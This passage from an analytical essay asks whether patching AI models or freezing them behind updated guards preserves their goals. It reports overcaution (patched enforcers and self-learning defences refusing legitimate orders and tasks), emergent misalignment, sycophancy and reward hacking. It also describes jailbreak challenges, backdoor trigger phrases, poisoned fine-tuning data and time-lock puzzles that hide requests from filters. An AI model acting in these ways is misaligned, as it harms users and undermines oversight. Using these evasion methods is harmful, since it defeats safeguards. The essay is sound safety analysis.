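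Still, v9 may have been vulnerable to new adversaries at 4,096 visits. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches. The new adversary might have done the same with more training, or it might never have improved.

KataGo also lost some strength as it became more robust. At 4,096 visits, the unpatched version won 66% of its games against v9, although both were far stronger than any human.

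### Why the repairs were so narrow

All nine adversaries captured rings, which differed in size, position and the arrangement of the stones inside them. A human player who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all, because the defence is to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

A person would therefore call this a single attack family, but no repair to KataGo stopped the whole family. In effect, the defender was much nearer to needing 7,485 rounds than 72. The number of patches a developer has released is a poor measure of a model's security, since a single patch that taught KataGo the general idea could have protected it better than all nine did.

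Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail to track a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. An adapted adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against such a program, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The researchers now think self-play is a more likely cause. A program trained only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

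*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs greatly reduced the ring adversary's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. But the test used an adversary trained to attack KataGo, and nobody adapted it to the new network. Patched versions of KataGo also did well against old adversaries, so we can't infer from this result how the combined network would do against an attacker who studied it.

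Small boards are more encouraging. The adversaries' characteristic attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go close to solved. A program that plays almost perfectly has few weaknesses left to find. Patching might therefore come to an end on a narrow enough task, but that is unlikely for a judge like MacAskill's.

### Successive versions of language models

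The Go researchers could change one thing at a time, whereas companies usually change many things when they update a language model. Outsiders often can't tell which of those changes were meant as patches.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the results don't show how well companies patch their models today. The paper tested whether misleading wording made the models misclassify text, whether jailbreaks written by three automated methods worked, and whether the models chose a correct answer over a plausible false one.

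Newer versions weren't consistently better. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best of the three versions tested, but it was the worst at classifying text. On the ordinary task of judging whether a film review was positive, it scored 18.9%, while the other two scored 87.4% and 74.2%. This was partly because its answers often didn't follow the required format, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that it misjudged the reviews.

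The next version of GPT-3.5, from January 2024, was easier to jailbreak again. Most of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected stopped working in November 2023, so GPT-3.5 may have lost some of that protection within a few months. But if OpenAI had provided the protection with a separate guard, the change may have had nothing to do with the model's weights.

GPT-4 followed a similar course. Of its four versions, the January 2024 one resisted all three jailbreak methods best, but the April one was the weakest against one of them. GPT-4o's November 2024 version, however, resisted jailbreaks better than earlier ones. Among the smallest Llama models, Llama 2 did best against all three methods, and the basic version of Llama 3 did worst against two of them. The smallest Qwen models became harder to jailbreak over time, but the newest medium-sized one was easier than its predecessors.

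These comparisons are weak evidence about patching itself. Llama 3 is a different model from Llama 2, not a patched copy, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what changed between versions of GPT. But the comparisons do show that users can't assume a newer version is safer, or that it keeps the previous version's protections.

Liu and colleagues also isolated the effect of safety training in a small experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples and tested it before and after. The trained model resisted all the jailbreak methods much better but did worse on three of the five text-classification tasks. A developer who tested only for jailbreaks would have missed the drop in classification performance.

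Training an attacker and a defender together, as in Go, can also help protect language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained this way. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it more often than a fixed set of prompts did, but less often than against models with other defences. Its advantage over those models was greatest against attacks written in readable language, which its training had mainly focused on. KataGo was likewise best protected against the kind of attack it had practised on.

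### What a higher price is worth

Making attacks more expensive can protect a model even if some weaknesses remain, because attackers may decide that looking for them isn't worth the cost. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model that decision. The defender chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees this and then chooses how hard to search. If both sides choose well, the probability that the attacker gets in first is

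p = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

or zero if mμ is at least θ. Here m is the rate at which the defender finds and removes a weakness before anyone has exploited it, and μ is the rate of repair after an attack. The attacker's position is summed up in θ, which rises with the value of a working attack and falls with the cost of searching.

With the paper's illustrative values, m = μ = 1 and θ = 4, the attacker succeeds half the time. If repairs took ten times as long, the probability would rise to 84%, and if they took a hundred times as long, to 95%, because the attacker searches harder when a successful attack would stay useful for longer. If nobody ever repaired the weakness and no guard blocked the attack, success would be certain under the formula. Quick repairs therefore discourage some attackers from searching at all, a benefit that the discovery model left out.

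The numbers are invented, and the model covers one weakness at a time, so we can't use it to decide how quickly a real company should patch. It also assumes that attackers want to keep benefiting over time. Someone who needs to mislead MacAskill's stored judge only once, to get a single ruling approved, wouldn't care much if the attack stopped working the next day.

In Go, patching protected well against known attacks and made new ones harder to develop. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo too hard to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might remove the remaining weaknesses. Neither has happened so far. The team stopped after nine rounds because it had used up its allotted compute, and the final version lost most of its games to the next adversary, except when it searched very deeply.

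## How patching can change a model's goals

Patching made KataGo slightly weaker at Go, and the researchers could measure the decline because every game has a winner. A model that judges disputes or enforces a constitution has no comparable measure of performance, so if a patch changed its goals, the risk described in the fourth premise, its developers might not notice.

### Why a repair changes more than its target

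Developers usually patch a model by training it on examples of an attack, each paired with the response they want. But this training changes weights that also help produce the model's responses to other inputs.

A very simple model shows how this works. It scores each input by multiplying the input's features by the weights and adding up the results, so that f(x) = θ · x. A training step on an attack a, with step size η and error e, changes the weights by η e a. The score of any other input b then changes by

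η e (a · b).

If a and b have no features in common, a · b is zero and the patch doesn't affect b. If both have length 1 and a · b is 0.3, a step that lowers the attack's score by 10 points also lowers b's score by 3, even if b is harmless. Roughly the same formula holds for a small training step in a real network, with gradients (how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly) in place of the features.

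Language models have a lot of this overlap. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow sets of answers and compared the models' internal activity before and after. The activity shifted in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. By one of two measures, the shifts were more similar where the prompts had overlapped more before training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which different narrow tasks changed overlapping parts of a network.

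In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how learning could change an AI system's goals. Engineers might be able to build a system that keeps its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit formula for ranking outcomes. It could then learn new facts without changing the formula. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI system does too, learning a better heuristic may shift its values.

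A separate formula might not be enough either, because it would refer to concepts the system has learned. Suppose a constitution protects peaceful assembly, and a patch teaches the enforcer that crowds gathering at night are usually a cover for an attack. The enforcer would then count fewer crowds as peaceful, even though the constitution's wording hadn't changed.

The three authors were mainly thinking of systems that keep learning while in use. A patch is a more controlled kind of learning, since developers choose the examples and can test the result before anyone relies on it.

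### An enforcer that refuses lawful orders

Some side effects of a patch leave the model's goals intact. Suppose attackers have been freeing prisoners by sending forged court orders to the AI enforcer in MacAskill's example. The regime trains the enforcer to refuse the forgeries, but the enforcer now also refuses some genuine release orders that look similar.

The enforcer may have lost a skill. If it can no longer tell a genuine seal from a forged one, it should still release the prisoner once a trusted official confirms the order. In that case its goal hasn't changed, and the regime could fix the problem with separate software that checks seals.

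If the enforcer refuses confirmed orders only when they resemble the forgeries, the problem is excessive refusal. This could easily happen if training rewarded it for refusing forged orders and never penalised it for refusing genuine ones.

Goal drift would affect more than these orders. The enforcer might start delaying releases that look nothing like the attack, or recommending longer sentences. Its behaviour would then fit the goal of keeping people locked up better than the goal of carrying out the courts' orders.

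The change could also be an improvement. If the founders wanted officials to confirm every unusual order and the original enforcer never asked them to, the patch has corrected a goal that was wrong from the start. A test that only measured how much the patched enforcer differs from the original would count this correction as drift.

If "goal" is defined by behaviour, excessive refusal and drift differ only in degree, and a prisoner whom the enforcer wrongly holds is no better off either way. But the regime needs to know which problem it has, because the remedies differ.

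Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving a less-informed copy of a system a faithful summary of what a more-informed copy wants, and having it judge whether the more-informed copy has broken a rule. A similar check could help here, with the unpatched original reviewing a sample of the patched enforcer's refusals. This should work when the refused orders are ordinary ones but not when they are the forgeries, because the original accepts those as genuine.

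Another patch could make the enforcer less quick to refuse, but it might have side effects too. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained two small models to stop refusing requests on one topic and measured refusals on six others. Mistral-7B's refusal score on the target topic, general safety, fell from 94 to about 37 out of 100, as intended. But its score also fell from 96.5 to 39.5 on a test of religious bias and from 67 to 10 on cybersecurity. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one point, so that test would not have revealed the change.

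The researchers then added examples of proper refusals on the affected topics to the training. This fully restored refusals on cybersecurity, but brought the bias score back only to 56.5. With a different training method, the same remedy restored both. A regime that wanted to loosen its enforcer's refusals would therefore need to test many kinds of orders, including ones unrelated to releasing prisoners.

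### Narrow training with broad effects

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could change its behaviour far beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

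A team at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not cause this misalignment.

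The OpenAI team's explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. The team found a pattern of internal activity that it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

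Other researchers have found large effects too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that 16.67% to 35% of answers were misaligned after narrow training on bad data, depending on the model and subject, while good data rarely produced any misaligned answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

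Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but doubt it is robust. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of bad advice no longer affected it. But the good examples were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. Developers who relied on the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

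Rao and colleagues also ran a standard jailbreak test and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because the training mostly changed how the model answered harmless questions. Developers who tested a patch only against jailbreaks could miss a serious change in the model's goals.

These experiments don't show that an ordinary patch has such effects, since developers try to patch a model with good answers. But answers that look good can cause problems too. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions, even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most heavily downvoted ones.

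Ordinary training can also weaken a model's refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose, and tested it on 330 forbidden requests. The share of responses given the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to the training reduced this to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

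Here the model may have lost some of its habit of refusing without acquiring a new aim. The models are also old, and a patch that trains a model to refuse an attack would presumably strengthen refusals. The main lesson for patching is that a model can lose its earlier safety training when developers train it on something else.

### Repairs and updates that went wrong

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) comes closer to testing a real patch. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. In one form, developers add a misleading cue to a prompt and train the model to process the prompt as it would without the cue. Other researchers had proposed consistency training as a remedy for jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes.

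Africa and Mani, of Britain's AI Security Institute, first trained open models to misbehave in specific ways and then tried to repair them. One method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by an average of 55 percentage points, but it increased sycophancy in the sycophantic models by 19 points. Those models were often sycophantic even without a misleading cue, so making them more consistent reinforced the sycophancy.

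Across the methods, the repair raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base Llama models but hardly changed it in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Companies usually deploy models of the instruction-trained kind, so the average effect on a deployed model would probably be smaller.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update shows how a company can change a model's behaviour without meaning to, although it wasn't a security patch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the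 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release, finishing on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

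This was goal drift in the behavioural sense, because the model put more weight on pleasing users and less on helping them. OpenAI could reverse it easily because it had kept the old version, and noticed it quickly because so many people used ChatGPT. If a patch made a stored judge slightly too likely to favour whoever spoke last, and the judge heard only three cases a year, people might not notice for decades.

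### Repairs that passed wider tests

Developers can limit side effects if they know what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and the agents worked on one at a time.

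Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests and disqualified any attempt that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one safety test, the improvement didn't generalise.

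This is good evidence that a repair can fix more than the exact cases its designers tested, but weaker evidence that it leaves a model's other goals unchanged. A method that made a model less deceptive but more sycophantic could have passed the checks on general ability.

Chen and colleagues recognised that fixing one fault can worsen another. In another experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to fix all ten faults together in an early version of Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that made one of the faults significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution produced a model that scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training.

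The researchers warn that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. That is a bigger problem for MacAskill's regime than for a company with a list of known faults. The regime would need a test for every part of the constitution's meaning that it wanted to preserve, including the parts the founders never wrote down.

### Patch data as a way in

Patching also gives attackers a chance to influence the data that developers train the model on, in addition to trying to mislead the finished model.

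Screening the data may not prevent this. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that no screening tool they tried flagged as harmful. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to as many as 87.3% of forbidden requests, up from 0%. Mixing in ten safety examples reduced that share to 13%.

Testing the finished model can fail too. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of forbidden requests without the phrase and 63.3% with it. A developer who didn't know the phrase might have approved the model.

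The team chose all the harmful data in these experiments, whereas an attacker who contaminated a patch would usually control only a small part of it. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They warn against treating lower percentages as safe, since earlier research had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

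Developers often use feedback from a deployed model's users to patch it, which gives outsiders some influence over the patch. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings. It doesn't report that anyone manipulated the ratings, but a group that could submit enough of them might push a model in a direction the group wanted. Attackers can also affect a patch without touching the training data directly, because developers respond to the attacks they see. A faction that wanted to keep certain prisoners locked up could send the enforcer obvious forgeries that closely resembled the genuine release orders, hoping the regime would train it to refuse both.

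Looking inside the model may give some warning. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their tests still showed 0% misalignment. But they already knew what kind of misalignment to look for, and they don't know how well the method would detect a kind nobody had seen before.

### How small risks add up

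Even if patches rarely shift a model's goals, the risk may be large over a long period. Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing a shift that nobody detects. Monthly patching for a century means 1,200 patches, so the chance of at least one undetected shift is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%.

If better tests caught nine in ten of those shifts, the chance per patch would fall to 0.01% and the chance over the century to about 11%.

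The 0.1% is only an assumption. Of the five major updates OpenAI had released to GPT-4o in about a year, one made the model sycophantic, which suggests a failure rate closer to 20% even if no other update failed. But those updates deliberately changed the model's personality, whereas a security patch could be much narrower. OpenAI also noticed the sycophancy within days, so it wouldn't count as an undetected shift in this calculation.

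How long a shift in the model's goals lasts also matters, and it depends on which version developers patch. If they always patch the latest version, every later version inherits the shift unless another patch happens to undo it. They could instead return to the stored original each month and train it on all the attacks they know about. A shift in May's version would then disappear in June, unless the new training caused it again.

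The table compares these approaches over a century, with no further tests. In the last row, each attack the training has to cover adds another 0.1% risk.

| Approach | Chance that at least one version drifts | Average total time with a drifted version in use |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the latest version | 70% | 42 years |
| Patch the original afresh, with a 0.1% risk each time | 70% | 5 weeks |
| Patch the original afresh, with a risk that grows as attacks accumulate | Almost 100% | 42 years |

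Starting afresh is therefore much safer if one large patch is about as risky as one small patch. If the risk grows with every attack the patch has to cover, the model spends as much time with shifted goals as it would if each patch built on the last, though in many separate periods. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth. Starting afresh also lets developers leave out a repair they later find harmful. If they had built on that repair, they would have to undo it or go back to an earlier version.

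All these figures assume that the patches are independent, which is unlikely if developers keep using the same methods. Suppose nine out of ten patching methods are safe and the tenth has a 1% chance of causing an undetected shift each time. A developer who picks a method at random and uses it for a century still faces an average risk of 0.1% per patch, but the chance of at least one shift is now only about 10%, not 70%. If the developer picked the bad method, the model's goals would almost certainly shift, typically about 12 times.

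Training data can also carry a shift from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mostly harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Starting again from the original weights wouldn't prevent this if the new training data included text written by the affected versions.

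Tests can also fail repeatedly in the same way. If none of a developer's tests measures sycophancy, running them every month won't detect it. Tests that compare each version only with the one before can also miss a gradual change. Suppose a test of the enforcer's fairness raises an alarm only when the score drops by more than 5 points, and every patch lowers the score by 2. Ten patches could then lower it by 20 points without an alarm. If the developers compared each version with the stored original, the same test would raise the alarm at the third patch.

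## Keeping the model frozen and updating the defences around it

Patching puts a model's goals at risk because it changes the weights. The third premise, that only changing the model removes an attack, is true if removing an attack means removing the weakness in the weights. But operators may only need to stop attackers from using that weakness, and they can try to do this from outside the model.

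AI companies already keep models frozen and update the defences around them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that a company can respond to a new jailbreak by filtering out the offending prompts, which is much cheaper and easier than retraining the model.

### How a guard stops an attack

In the basic design, a guard first estimates how likely each input is to be an attack. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the frozen model receives the input and makes its judgement. The guard then checks the judgement before anything acts on it. If the guard flags either the input or the judgement, a default applies, such as refusing the request or passing it to a person. When someone discovers an attack that got through, engineers retrain the guard and leave the model unchanged.

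Write M(x) for the frozen model's response to an input x, G_t for the guard in use at time t, and D for the default. The system's response is then

S_t(x) = M(x) if G_t passes both x and M(x), and D otherwise.

Only the guard around the model changes over time. An attacker needs an input that both misleads the model and gets past the current guard. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has said that the separate safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5 keep working even if someone overcomes the model's refusals.

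### Anthropic's guard and its public test

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-studied guard of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They first listed, in ordinary language, the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but blocks recipes for mustard gas. (Anthropic calls the list a constitution, but it is unrelated to the constitution MacAskill's regime wants to preserve.) A language model then wrote requests and answers for every item on the list, and software created more versions by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak styles.

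The team trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer as soon as the estimated risk passes a threshold. To cover a new threat, engineers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. No single jailbreak got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to a bug that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had triggered a stop.

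The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a version that refused fewer requests and used less compute. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, this version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased compute use by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

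Anthropic had left the classifiers unchanged all week, so they were a fixed target too, and they failed as one would expect a fixed target to. The company said that in normal use it could have watched for users who kept triggering the classifiers, and retrained the classifiers once it found a weakness. The participants also had an automatic grader, which real attackers lack, to tell them whether each answer was detailed enough.

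### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier checking only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that checks the question and answer together.

That guard was expensive, so they put a probe in front of it. A probe is a simple formula that estimates risk from the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system then uses the output of both to decide. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model.

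The table compares four versions. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an undefended model's.

| Guard | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
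| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an undefended model gives.

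If the final guard had been no better than the first one in the table, testers would have expected about 3.7 finds in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final guard is therefore probably better than the first, but a single find is too little evidence to show that it is better than the other two.

Participants in the reward programme may also miss jailbreaks that specialists would find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third guard in the table, but outside experts found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI believes the technique it announced in February 2026 was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

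Getting past a guard can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack on the earlier guard, and to 32% under another. This loss is a much greater obstacle for someone who wants expert help with a weapon than for someone who wants a stored judge to make a mistake, since an impaired judge may serve that purpose just as well.

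Probes suit frozen models particularly well because engineers fit each probe to one model's internal activity. A patch that changes this activity may make the probe less accurate. In a frozen model, the same input always produces the same activity.

### Retraining a guard after an attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of relying on quick repairs to the guard. They asked how much a guard could learn from a single successful attack, rather than trying to find one that would stop everything. They took one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, and retrained the guard on these together with harmless prompts.

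Averaged over three models, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For attacks using altered strategies that the guard hadn't seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded when the guard trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations. The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

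This guard often blocked much of an attack family after learning from one member, which KataGo's patches failed to do. But the guard faced an easier test, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas the Go adversaries trained against each new defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the guard learned might design attacks to evade it.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that developers could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it, but a forged document that misleads a stored model acting as a judge may never be detected. They think rapid response works best where each failure does little harm.

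Companies now use this approach on leading models. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases before restoring access on 1 July. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

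Good guards may protect an old model about as well as a new one. In the UK institute's tests, a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort. A frozen model falls further behind in capability every year, but its operators can keep working on its guard.

### A defence that learns while it runs

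Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared fixed defences with one that keeps learning while the model's weights stay frozen. After each task, another copy of the same model acts as a judge and reads the full record of what the model did. If the judge finds that an attack succeeded, the system writes a general rule about what to check for next time. Before later tasks, it adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions. Strictly speaking, this is a kind of memory rather than a guard.

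The researchers attacked each defence with two automated methods that revise their prompts after every failure. The table shows attack success rates on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed guard) | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor (fixed set of safety rules) | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 17.8% | 7.8% |

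The advantage was smaller on some other models. On Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 10.4% of the time against the learning defence and 12.2% against SafeHarbor.

To see how much continued learning helped, the team stopped it after the first 100 requests in a series of X-Teaming attacks on another model, GLM-5.2. Over the whole series, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when learning stopped early, and 9.4% when it continued. Most of the protection therefore came from the early rules. But the series was short, and a fixed set of rules would presumably do worse as attackers spent longer studying it.

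Learning also reduced the model's performance on legitimate tasks. The system wrote 14 rules from 11 successful attacks. When the researchers applied these rules to legitimate tasks, the model's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7% and it began to refuse 5.1% of the tasks. When the system kept learning during the legitimate tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. The judge misclassified some of these tasks as attacks because they involved steps that looked harmful out of context, and the new rules then blocked similar legitimate work. Le and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could build up over time, and they cite research in which attackers planted false experiences in an agent's memory.

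### Puzzles a guard can't solve

Companies want a guard to be small and fast because it has to check everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* shows how an attacker could exploit the difference in computing power between such a guard and the model behind it.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve, but only by working through a fixed number of steps in order. One kind starts with a number n that is the product of two secret primes, and asks for

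r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r t times in a row and taking the remainder after division by n. Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, and gets 16. The puzzle's author knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, and the author can replace it with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle n is far too large to factor, and t can be in the billions.

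If a prompt hides a request in a time-lock puzzle that the model has time to solve but the guard does not, only the model can read the request. The paper proves that, if secure time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models any guard that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell such prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses artificial models, built to solve the puzzle and obey what is inside it. The claim in Quanta Magazine's title that AI protections will "always" have holes is therefore stronger than the theorem. But the article also describes an October 2025 experiment in which researchers disguised forbidden requests with a very simple puzzle that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could solve but their filters couldn't.

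The theorem covers guards that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't apply to a probe. It also doesn't apply to a guard with as much computing power as the model. The paper's objection to a guard that strong is that a company might as well use it instead of the model, and would also have to make sure the guard itself was safe.

That is a fair objection for a company. But MacAskill's regime values its judge's goals rather than its power, and if the judge hears three cases a year, the regime could easily run a guard with a thousand times as much computing power. A separate theorem in the paper would still limit how well that guard could check the judge's rulings. It shows that in some settings no practical guard can recognise a harmful output, even with more computing time than the model had, because the harm appears only when someone acts on it. As an example of an output that is hard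 to assess, the paper gives a cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends dropping certain kinds of client.

### A guard that blocks genuine appeals

A more powerful guard would also have more influence over what the regime does. The guard controls which inputs reach the model and which of the model's judgements take effect, so changing the guard can change the goals of the whole system even though the model stays the same.

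Suppose the regime's frozen enforcer handles 200,000 requests a year, including 100 appeals from prisoners who have a new witness, and grants 40 of those appeals. A faction then starts sending 50 appeals a year with forged witness statements, and the enforcer grants 40 of these too. When the regime finds out, its engineers retrain the guard on the forgeries. The retrained guard blocks 48 of the 50 forged appeals, but also 70 of the 100 genuine ones.

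| Each year | Old guard | Retrained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners freed on forged evidence | 40 | 1 or 2 |
| Prisoners freed on genuine evidence | 40 | 12 |

The enforcer would still rule as it always did on any appeal that reached it, so a test of the stored model would show that its goals were intact. But the regime now keeps 28 people in prison each year whom the founders' enforcer would have released. The 70 wrongly blocked appeals would barely affect the usual measure of a guard's side effects, because they are only 0.035% of all requests. Anthropic's 2026 guard refuses a larger share of ordinary traffic than that.

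The error may also reinforce itself. The enforcer never rules on a blocked appeal, so the engineers have nothing to compare the guard's decision with. If they assume every blocked appeal was a forgery and train the next guard on that assumption, it will probably block even more genuine appeals.

If a blocked appeal leaves the prisoner in jail by default, the guard has in effect decided the case, but if the appeal goes to an investigator, the guard has only delayed it. The regime could also let the stored enforcer rule on the blocked appeals without acting on the rulings. The enforcer would rule in favour of about 66 of the 118, of which 28 are genuine and 38 are forgeries. It can't tell the genuine appeals from the forgeries, but investigators would have only 66 witnesses to check.

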